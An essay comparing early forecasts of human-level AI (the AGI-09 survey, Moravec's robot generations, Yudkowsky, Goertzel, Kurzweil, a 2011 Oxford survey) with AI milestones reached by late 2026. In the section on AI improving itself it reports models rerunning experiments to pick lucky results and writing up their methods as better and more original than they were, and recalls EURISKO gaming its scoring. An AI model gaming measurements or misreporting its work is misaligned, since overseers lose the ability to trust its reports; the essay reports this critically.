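The 2010 essay's author was one of 21 respondents to a survey at AGI-09 in Washington in March 2009. They estimated when machines would reach four abilities, ranging from a child's schoolwork to superhuman intelligence. Machines have since shown three of the four, at least in a narrow form, and each came earlier than the typical respondent expected. By contrast, the general-purpose robots that Hans Moravec expected first in his 1993 forecast have still not arrived, though the reasoning he expected robots to acquire last already exists in machines without bodies.

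### The AGI-09 survey

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) adapted its questions from earlier surveys of experts, chiefly one on how airborne particles affect the climate. Eleven of the 21 respondents were at universities, including six PhD students. Eight worked for AI research groups, information technology organisations or large companies, one was an administrator at a nonprofit and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research. The respondents answered on paper and not anonymously, and the response rate is unknown, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) point out in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

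The four milestones were passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. For each, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. Some asked which version of the Turing test to assume. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the researchers steered them towards an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by using tricks.

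The median respondent gave a 50% chance of third-grade ability by 2030, a Turing test pass by 2040 and Nobel-quality science by 2045. The median date for superhuman intelligence was also 2045, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

Respondents disagreed widely. For the Turing test, the median 10% date was 2020 and the median 90% date was 2075. Nader Elhefnawy tallied the best guesses in a blog post with the same title as the magazine write-up, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*. Fifteen of the 21 expected a Turing test pass by the 2040s. Eleven expected superhuman intelligence by then, but nine answered "never". If two of the eleven had answered "never" instead, the median answer would have been "never".

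The optimists tended to expect the milestones at about the same time. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a Slashdot summary by destinyland, reports that seven respondents predicted Nobel-quality science within twenty years, and that five of those expected superhuman intelligence along with it. When respondents were asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding (some forms said $1 billion by mistake), they moved their estimates by only a few years.

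### Would science be easier than small talk?

Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the other three. Some thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test. One argued that a machine clever enough to pass the test would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought that both tasks needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that the Turing test also required faking human irrationality and emotion.

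The essay made this argument at greatest length. It argued that human minds get bored, wander off and care about sex, none of which helps anyone do science, so imitating them would be extra work that nobody had a good reason to pay for. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* added the assumption that the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose a lesser intelligence fairly quickly.

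Another respondent pointed out that advances in language processing might let a program pass the third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec's forecast grew out of a surprise in the early years of AI. By the 1960s, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year university students. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, much worse than a six-month-old baby could do.

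*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives an evolutionary explanation. Animals have survived by seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both superbly and people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are bad at it. In Moravec's example, two chess machines at his university ranked among the world's top hundred players, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox.

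He concluded that robots would have to repeat the evolution of animals, starting with movement. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, set out four generations of "universal robots", about a decade apart:

| Decade | Animal equivalent | Computing power (MIPS) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | 1,000 | Finding its way around and handling everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | Mammal, such as a mouse | 30,000 | Learning from its own successes and failures |
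| 2020–2030 | Primate, such as a monkey | 1,000,000 | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world and imitating others |
| 2030–2040 | Human | 3,000,000 (30,000,000 in the 1994 version) | Reasoning |

The reptile-level robots would work in factories and warehouses and later in some homes. With the right programs they might prepare gourmet meals, tune up cars or weed lawns, though most would have "the personality of a washing machine". Owners might train the next generation by saying "good!" or "bad!". Moravec thought these robots could become the largest industry on earth.

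Reasoning may be easy for machines, but he put it last because he expected the rest of the AI industry to be perfecting it separately. He thought that reasoning programs "should be quite superhuman" forty years on, in about 2033, but that their weakness would be needing small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared for them. A robot with a labelled, constantly updated model of its surroundings could supply that information automatically. For example, if told that water was running in the bathtub, it could simulate the tub, foresee the flood and turn off the tap. Robots would therefore reach humans' general competence only when the two lines of work were combined. He told *Wired* in 1995 that robots as smart as people could exist by 2040, according to Elon University's database.

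### Conversation

Fluent conversation came before most of the abilities that Moravec and the survey respondents expected. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. *Who are you?* reports that they recognised bots only 60% of the time.

Jones and Bergen's 2025 test was stricter, because judges compared a person and a machine side by side. In it, 126 students and 158 online participants played 1,023 games. When told to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games. Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 56% of its games with the same persona, which is statistically no different from guessing. With only basic instructions, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36% and Llama's to 38%.

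Those lower figures support the respondents who thought the test was about faking. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. The essay predicted that the faking would take a development effort, but it took only about a page of instructions. In the Finnish experiment of May 2026, the model wrote its own instructions after reading a description of the game.

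Critics object that the 2025 test was too easy. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a perfect imitator should score 50%, because judges would be guessing. A score of 73% means judges had a mistaken idea of how people write. The paper argues that humans also do badly in this very simple version of the test.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, which is closer to the hour that the survey's researchers had in mind, and the judges did no better than chance. But both players had to type, so each judge asked only about five questions. *Cultural Competence in Context* shows that the judges' methods also mattered. Judges who relied on slang and typing errors were wrong more often than right, while those who probed the known weaknesses of language models did better than chance, although there were only 24 such attempts.

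Machines have therefore passed the Turing test against ordinary judges, fifteen years before the survey's median date. If the median respondent's probability rose evenly between their 10% and 50% dates, they gave this about a one-in-five chance of happening by 2025. Nobody has shown that a machine can get through an hour of continuous questioning by the experts imagined in the essay.

### Exams and programming

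AI took longer to do well on school exams than their difficulty for children would suggest. In 2016 the Allen Institute for AI ran a public contest on science questions for eighth-graders, who are about thirteen. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and the best got about 59% of the multiple-choice questions right. Three years later the institute's own program scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions from New York state's eighth-grade science exam, excluding those with diagrams.

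Arithmetic word problems came next. In 2021, OpenAI gave the same problems to a small group of children aged nine to twelve and to its best system. The children scored 60% and the system 55%. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on the full set of problems and also passed the American bar exam. If a written exam is enough, AI reached the third-grade milestone in about 2022, eight years before the survey's median forecast. The respondent who distinguished passing the exam from having a child's abilities was right, since the same systems could not do many other things a third-grader can.

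The survey had no milestone for programming, but one respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour". That forecast runs to 2039, so it can't be judged yet. Of those four fields, AI has advanced fastest in programming. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the average entrant in online programming contests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved eleven.

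### Mathematics and laboratory science

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and the positions of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out.

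It was one of many results that autumn. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made headway on about one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

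On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the conjecture in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). A grid of numbers has a determinant, which a computer can find quickly, and a similar-looking quantity called the permanent. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can find the permanent of a large grid. The related, more famous question of whether P equals NP was still open in early December.

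Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis could expect the field's highest honours. By that standard, the Nobel milestone was met in 2026, nineteen years before the median date.

Laboratory science is less far along. AlphaFold, which contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is a specialised program that people built to predict protein structures, whereas the respondents were asked about AGI. General models are starting to contribute. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five intended targets. Only about 11% of the designs worked, and specialised models helped choose the candidates. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a protein has to be made and tested.

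### Robots

The first of Moravec's robot generations has not yet arrived. About 4.7 million industrial robots worked in factories in 2024, but most repeated fixed movements. Household robots are still mainly vacuum cleaners, which do only one of the many jobs he had in mind.

Humanoid robots are the closest thing to his universal robot, and they are in trials and early sales. Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over eleven months, which is useful work but only one task. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, an employee was controlling it remotely, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

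Some demonstrations look much better. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's log of AI milestones, lists a February 2025 demonstration in which Figure's robots picked up objects, used drawers and refrigerators, and worked together, all with one neural network. The company said it had not trained the network separately for each task. A household robot would need to do such tasks every day without breaking things, which a video of one success doesn't show.

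Computing power is no longer the obstacle that Moravec took it to be. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer released in 2025, does about 8 trillion 32-bit operations per second, eight times his figure for the monkey stage. The difficulty in his chess example has been only partly solved. Home chess robots with a camera and an arm have been on sale since 2022, but they use a board and pieces that are known in advance. At a Moscow tournament in 2022, a chess robot grabbed and broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent who had moved too soon.

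### The two orders compared

This table lists the abilities in the order of their forecast dates. The survey dates are the medians for a 50% chance.

| Ability | Forecast | What happened | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | 2000–2010 (Moravec) | Trials and early sales | Not met |
| Robots that learn on the job | 2010–2020 (Moravec) | Nearly all training takes place before delivery | Not met |
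| Robots that rehearse and imitate | 2020–2030 (Moravec) | Demonstrations | Still open |
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 (survey) | About 2022, in written exams | Met on time |
| Robots that reason like people | 2030–2040 (Moravec) | Reasoning exists, but mostly without the robot | Still open |
| Turing test | 2040 (survey) | 2025, with ordinary judges | Met on time |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 (survey) | 2026, in mathematics | Met on time |
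| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 (survey) | Not yet, across all fields | Still open |

So far, the abilities have come in the order the survey's medians implied, with schoolwork first, then the Turing test, then great science. Respondents who put science ahead of the Turing test were wrong by about a year and a half, though they may have been right if only an hour-long Turing test with expert judges counts.

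People at the AGI conference gave dates that were eight to nineteen years too late for the three milestones that have arrived. AI Impacts warned that the attendees were probably more optimistic than most experts, and Elhefnawy guessed that their dates would be too early.

The abilities on Moravec's list have arrived in nearly the reverse order, although his paradox predicted that reasoning would be the easy part. His mistake was to think that machines would need a robot's knowledge of the physical world before they could reason about everyday life. Language models got much of that knowledge from text, and most can explain why an unattended bath will overflow.

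### Why a child's progress was a poor guide

The survey's milestones follow the order of a human life, from primary school to adult conversation to Nobel-level science. *How long until human-level AI?* explains that, with human development as the model, one might expect Nobel-level science to take much longer than social conversation. At the same conference, Goertzel and Vladimir Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool", where early systems would show their abilities on the sort of tasks small children do. According to *Paper Summary*, a review of their proposal, the Turing test was too hard a starting point because it demands an adult's knowledge.

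For people, these stages build on one another. A Nobel laureate can also chat, do a third-grader's homework and clear the table, so the highest milestone a person has reached is good evidence that they can do everything below it. The same isn't true of machines. The adult knowledge that made the Turing test look so hard was among the easiest things for language models to acquire, because people had already written it down. Few people have written down how hard to grip a wet glass, and reading can't replace practice at it.

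Respondents also misjudged the gaps between milestones because they reasoned from human careers. A teenager who wins an Olympiad medal usually needs ten years or more to become a leading mathematician, and most medallists never do. Machines went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months. Computers can check proofs automatically, so a model can practise on millions of problems and get feedback on each attempt, which no student has time to do.

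Machines are still worse than people at figuring out new video games, which even children can do. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A score of 100% means finishing every game about as efficiently as people do. People could solve all of the games, while the best models scored under 1%.

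Models have since closed most of that gap. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) and a companion post report that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% on the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. That same month, three computer scientists credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas for the fastest possible kind of method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades.

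## Did they foresee how AI would be built?

The early forecasters mostly did not foresee how AI would be built. They backed four broad routes to AGI: a program that rewrites itself, a mind assembled from hand-designed parts, a copy of the brain's methods, and learning systems that improve as hardware gets faster. The leading systems of 2026 came from the last route, as Hans Moravec and Shane Legg had expected, but neither man foresaw that these systems would get most of their knowledge from text.

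### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's example of a self-improving program was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford around 1980. It was a collection of rules of thumb for inventing things, and it could apply the rules to one another and keep the variants that scored well. In 1981 and 1982 it designed fleets that won the national championship of a spaceship war game, though Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. The scoring was flawed, and one rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to the record of useful discoveries that other rules had made.

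In his June 1999 message, Yudkowsky described how programs of this kind might lead to the Singularity. Over about five years, at a cost of a hundred billion dollars, they would unify the world's corporate software. Volunteers would then start a huge open-source project to build a human-equivalent AI, running on personal computers linked over the internet. One night the AI would work out how to design AI better than its developers could. Each new version would be better at this than the one before, and in less than a day the AI would solve nanotechnology.

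The scenario depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes time T and every later round takes k times as long as the one before it. If k is less than 1, any number of rounds fits into a total time of T/(1 − k). Yudkowsky's 1996 arithmetic had T at eighteen months and k at one half, which gives his three years. If k is 1 or more, the rounds never speed up and there is no explosion. The rounds speed up only if the program's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. With EURISKO, the difficulty grew faster. Lenat had to keep supplying new ideas, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand.

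Yudkowsky offered the scenario as a possibility, so only its mechanism can be judged. He was perceptive in describing "scalable code" that gets qualitatively better with more computing power, and he expected it to revive demand for hardware after a slump. Language models do improve this way, and in 2024 they made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. But he thought the code would improve by searching the internet for software components and testing them, whereas companies collected the internet's text and trained neural networks on it.

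He also assumed that an AI could make itself cleverer by editing its own code. The code that runs a language model is short, and nearly all of the model's ability lies in billions of numbers set during training. A company usually has to train for weeks or months to get a much better model, so even a brilliant new idea would not produce a cleverer machine within hours.

### Minds assembled from parts

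Ben Goertzel thought general intelligence needed a cognitive architecture, a hand-designed plan for a mind with separate parts for memory, reasoning, attention and goals. His company Novamente worked on one such design in the 2000s, and in 2008 he released part of it as the open-source project OpenCog.

OpenCog's parts share one large network of concepts, in which each link has a number for how strongly the system believes it. One part draws conclusions from the links using a form of probabilistic logic. Another breeds small programs by keeping and varying the ones that work. A third allocates processor time like money, giving more to useful memories. If a virtual dog had to fetch a ball that had rolled behind a wall, the logic part could infer that the ball was still there while the program-breeding part tried out ways of walking round. If one part got stuck, another could take over the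 problem through the shared network. Goertzel called this cooperation "cognitive synergy", and he planned to teach the system in stages, as a child learns.

In an interview with Norman Nason, published as *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel rejected the view that researchers could reach AGI by solving many small problems and joining the solutions together. He called AGI and narrow AI "qualitatively very different problems". He was right that combining a chess program, a route planner and a face recogniser would not produce general ability. But the most general systems built so far came from training on a very narrow task, predicting the next word of a text.

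In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he had seven years left by the 2009 Singularity Summit, and that he said the ten years applied only if people really tried. OpenCog's roadmap then listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019–2021, a target the project missed. According to The NESS (2024), he more recently forecast a superintelligent AGI within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032, so that forecast is still open. His caveat partly excuses the 2006 date, because OpenCog only ever had a small team and little money. However, more money would have paid for more work on OpenCog's parts, and the systems that succeeded did not have such parts.

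Engineers are again building something like a cognitive architecture. To turn a language model into an agent, they surround it with software that stores notes, searches the Web, runs programs and keeps a list of goals. But the reasoning, which OpenCog's designers wanted to build by hand, takes place in the trained network.

### Copying the brain's methods

Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to supply the software for human-level AI. In his 2005 book he argued that brain scanners, like computers, were improving exponentially, and that researchers had already modelled a few regions, including parts of the hearing system. He thought they could work through the rest one by one and have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. In his view, engineers would need to copy only the method each region used, not every neuron.

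Kurzweil made a similar case to senior AI researchers in July 2006. In the title of his talk, he predicted that an AI would pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century, or by 2031, two years later than in his book. The notes in Chao and Aggarwal's *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006) include Minsky's point that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie shoelaces.

Neuroscience has not got that far. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram does not explain what the circuits compute. Language models use little from brain science beyond the idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections, which dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029 even if he was wrong about how it would happen.

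### Learning that grows with the hardware

Moravec and Legg both expected machines to learn most of their abilities, and thought faster computers would let simple learning methods do much more. Moravec's robots would learn from success and failure, then by rehearsing in a simulated world. Legg's approach was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. His 2008 doctoral thesis defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition suits reinforcement learning because a programmer can supply the environments and rewards and let the program learn the rest.

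DeepMind, the company he co-founded, followed this plan. By 2015 a single program had learned 49 Atari video games using only the screen images and the score, and on 29 of them it scored more than three quarters as high as a professional games tester. But it had to train a network from scratch for each game. Games provide a clear reward, but a program can learn almost nothing about the rest of the world from them.

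### What 35 people thought in 2011

The communities never agreed on a route. On 16 January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, surveyed attendees at a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports responses from 35 people, about 41% of those present. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can replace people in virtually all mental work, including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

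Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming no global catastrophe:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest answer | 2015 | 2030 | 2050 |
| First quartile | 2020 | 2040 | 2100 |
| Median | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Third quartile | 2030 | 2080 | 2250 |
| Latest answer, apart from "never" | 2080 | 3050 | 10,000 |

Two people implied it was impossible, and three put the chance of it ever happening between 50% and 90%. The median 50% date matches the one experts gave in 2026, though the definitions differed. The 2011 respondents were somewhat more cautious than those at the AGI-09 conference, particularly about the late dates.

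Respondents thought industry, academia and the military were about equally likely to build human-level AI, and much more likely than small groups or open-source projects. Under "other", one person suggested the finance industry and another an accident in a narrow AI project. So far industry has led by a wide margin. But small groups deserved more weight than they got, because DeepMind was only a few months old at the time and OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a handful of researchers, though both needed a large company's money to go further.

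Thirty-two people predicted how brain-like the first human-level machine would be. Eight chose a very close copy of a brain, twelve a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve something entirely artificial, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in ten, so the group showed no clear preference. At AGI-09, by contrast, most respondents favoured designs that combined several methods, as Goertzel's did. We won't know which forecast was right until a human-level machine exists. A descendant of today's language models would fall somewhere between the second and third descriptions, because its connections loosely resemble the brain's but its training method has no known counterpart there.

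The form asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years, and ten of the 24 free-text answers involved copying a brain or matching an animal, from a mouse to an ape. Nobody mentioned a program that learned from large amounts of text. The closest answer combined brain emulation with the "semantic web", a plan to label Web pages so that machines could interpret them. Some of the other milestones have since been reached. One respondent named passing a Turing test, which happened in 2025, and another named AI mathematicians as good as the best humans, which arguably happened in 2026. If they were right, human-level AI should arrive by about 2031.

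Most respondents expected the consequences to be extreme, and many gave high probabilities to both a very good and a very bad outcome. The median respondent also gave IBM's Watson a 64.5% chance of beating the two greatest champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Watson won a month later, which gave the median forecast a Brier score of 0.13.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the sample was small and self-selected, and that visitors who came in groups probably shared opinions. Sandberg (2011), in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, added that people who answer such surveys seem to have "a fairly similar mental model". The respondents did give similar dates, but they expected different methods.

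### What worked

Companies build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they give a large neural network a vast amount of text and have it predict each next token. If the network gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so the loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Training adjusts all the network's parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Some grasp of the argument or plot helps in predicting the last line of a proof or the end of a detective story, and the network picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning during training.

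A pretrained network only continues text. To make it useful, companies ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. In 2022 OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Since 2024 companies have also rewarded results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Legg's method plays a large part in today's systems, but companies apply it to a network already trained on much of what people have written.

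The AGI community had one project focused on text. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, offered a prize for the best compression of 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. He considered compression a measure of intelligence because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. A token to which the program assigns probability p needs only log₂(1/p) bits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. But Hutter's contest required programs to run on one ordinary computer within hours, so entrants could not try the large networks that later succeeded. GPT-3's training text was more than ten thousand times as long as the contest's.

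Others saw the value of text but wanted to convert it into another form. *DARPA's 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* describes the agency's Machine Reading programme, which aimed to turn ordinary writing into the formal statements that reasoning programs use. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon system that DARPA helped to fund, began collecting such statements from the Web in 2010. It classified internet cookies as baked goods and drew further wrong conclusions from that. A language model does not use such fixed categories and distinguishes the two kinds of cookie by context.

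| Route | Main backer | Expected source of knowledge | Place in the leading systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that rewrites itself | Yudkowsky | Experiments on its own code | AI writes code, but people direct the research |
| Cognitive architecture | Goertzel | Experience in a virtual or robot body | Memory and tools around a language model |
| Copy of the brain's methods | Kurzweil | Brain scans | Artificial neurons, loosely |
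| Learning that grows with hardware | Moravec, Legg | Practice and rewards | The core method, applied first to text |

### Has AI begun to improve itself?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), says engineers increasingly have it write the tests and check the code as well. Clark also cites METR's figures for the length of software task that the best model completes half the time: four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, forty minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. Based on the models' release dates, the length doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1 and every four months between o1 and GPT-5.2. Progress has therefore sped up, as Yudkowsky's scenario requires, but over years instead of hours, and while companies were also multiplying their spending.

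METR examined how much AI itself was contributing to AI development at Anthropic in October 2026, and AP (2026) reported its finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

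METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more computing power for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. With computing power fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2 raised to the power 1/0.55). If computing power doubles too, twice the labour is enough. The amount of AI help needed to double speed therefore depends on how much computing power the researchers gained.

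Writing code is also only part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but the fair figure was 15% because the method slowed training so much. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

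Both models reran nearly identical experiments and picked the luckiest results, and their write-ups made the methods look better and more original than they were. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". One of EURISKO's rules had similarly exploited the program's scoring by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. An AI that improves itself overnight needs a reliable way to measure whether each version is better, or it might raise its score without improving.

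Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training text did better, but still didn't match it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate experiment in which agents attempted two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the scientists who had done the original work rejected both results. These tests covered a few models and three problems, and Owen and Bye stress that scores are rising fast, but in 2026 people still choose the questions and check the answers.

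### Algorithms or hardware?

Moravec thought computing power set the pace of AI, while John McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gave McCarthy's side some support when he wrote on X that much of the recent growth in models' abilities came from better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. His view carries weight because in 2020 he and Kaplan led the research showing that a language model's loss falls predictably as computing power grows.

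"Better algorithms" here means algorithms that let a model reach the same ability with less computing power, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Claude Opus 4.6, which completes twelve-hour tasks half the time, was probably trained with less than 10²⁶, which is about five times GPT-4's total. Five times the computing power would not by itself turn a model that manages four-minute tasks into one that manages tasks 180 times as long.

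McCandlish's statement covers only most of the models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

Hardware also affects which algorithms are worth using. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, processes all the words in a passage at once, while the older LSTM design took them one at a time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. At 10¹⁵ operations, it needed about a sixth as much computing power as the LSTM to do equally well, and at 10¹⁷ it needed one twenty-eighth. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, gives about one ninety-first.

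These numbers support Moravec over the long run. He said AI researchers were still using 1-MIPS computers in 1990. Such a computer would have taken 32 years to perform 10¹⁵ operations, so a researcher who had thought of the Transformer then could not have shown that it worked well. McCarthy's Einsteins would have needed faster machines to recognise the right idea.

Over a few years the effect is probably smaller. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies measure their algorithms every few months, at roughly the scale they are using. If so, little of the gain they record would come from growth in scale, and McCandlish's claim about recent years could still be right. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data that would settle this, because it bears on whether AI could improve rapidly through software alone,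 as Yudkowsky imagined.

Finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need computing power. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

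## Were they more accurate than other forecasters of their time?

Few forecasters foresaw how AI would be built, but their dates differed. In polls from 2005 to 2016, groups of enthusiasts usually expected human-level AI ten to fifty years sooner than other groups did. If human-level AI means a machine that passes for human in conversation, every group's dates were too late, but the enthusiasts' were the closest. If it means a machine that can replace skilled workers, it has not arrived, and it is too early to say which group was closer. Individuals such as Yudkowsky, whose predicted dates have already passed, did worse than any of the groups.

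### Polls of enthusiasts and of everyone else

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) summarises the polls. In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge polled 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, few of whom worked on AI. In 2006 people at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, voted with wireless handsets. In 2007 Bruce Klein, who then worked for Goertzel's company Novamente and for the Singularity Institute, ran an informal online poll. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the 888 respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind. In 2011 and 2012 the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, about half of whom worked on AGI.

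Müller and Bostrom made the fairest comparison by asking four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013: people at two linked AGI conferences, people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living AI authors. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

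The last two columns of the table compare each group's median date with the dates for a loose and a strict standard. The loose standard is passing for human in a short conversation, dated to 2025. The strict one is replacing skilled workers in every non-physical occupation, for which the table uses 2050, the median expert's date in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel.

| Poll | Who answered | Median date | Against 2025 (loose) | Against 2050 (strict) |
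|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts | 2085 | 60 years late | 35 years late |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at an AI conference | After 2056 | Over 31 years late | Over 6 years late |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people, probably futurists | 2030–2050 | 5–25 years late | 0–20 years early |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | 2040 | 15 years late | 10 years early |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 people at a machine intelligence conference | 2050 | 25 years late | Same year |
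| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 interviewees | 2035 | 10 years late | 15 years early |
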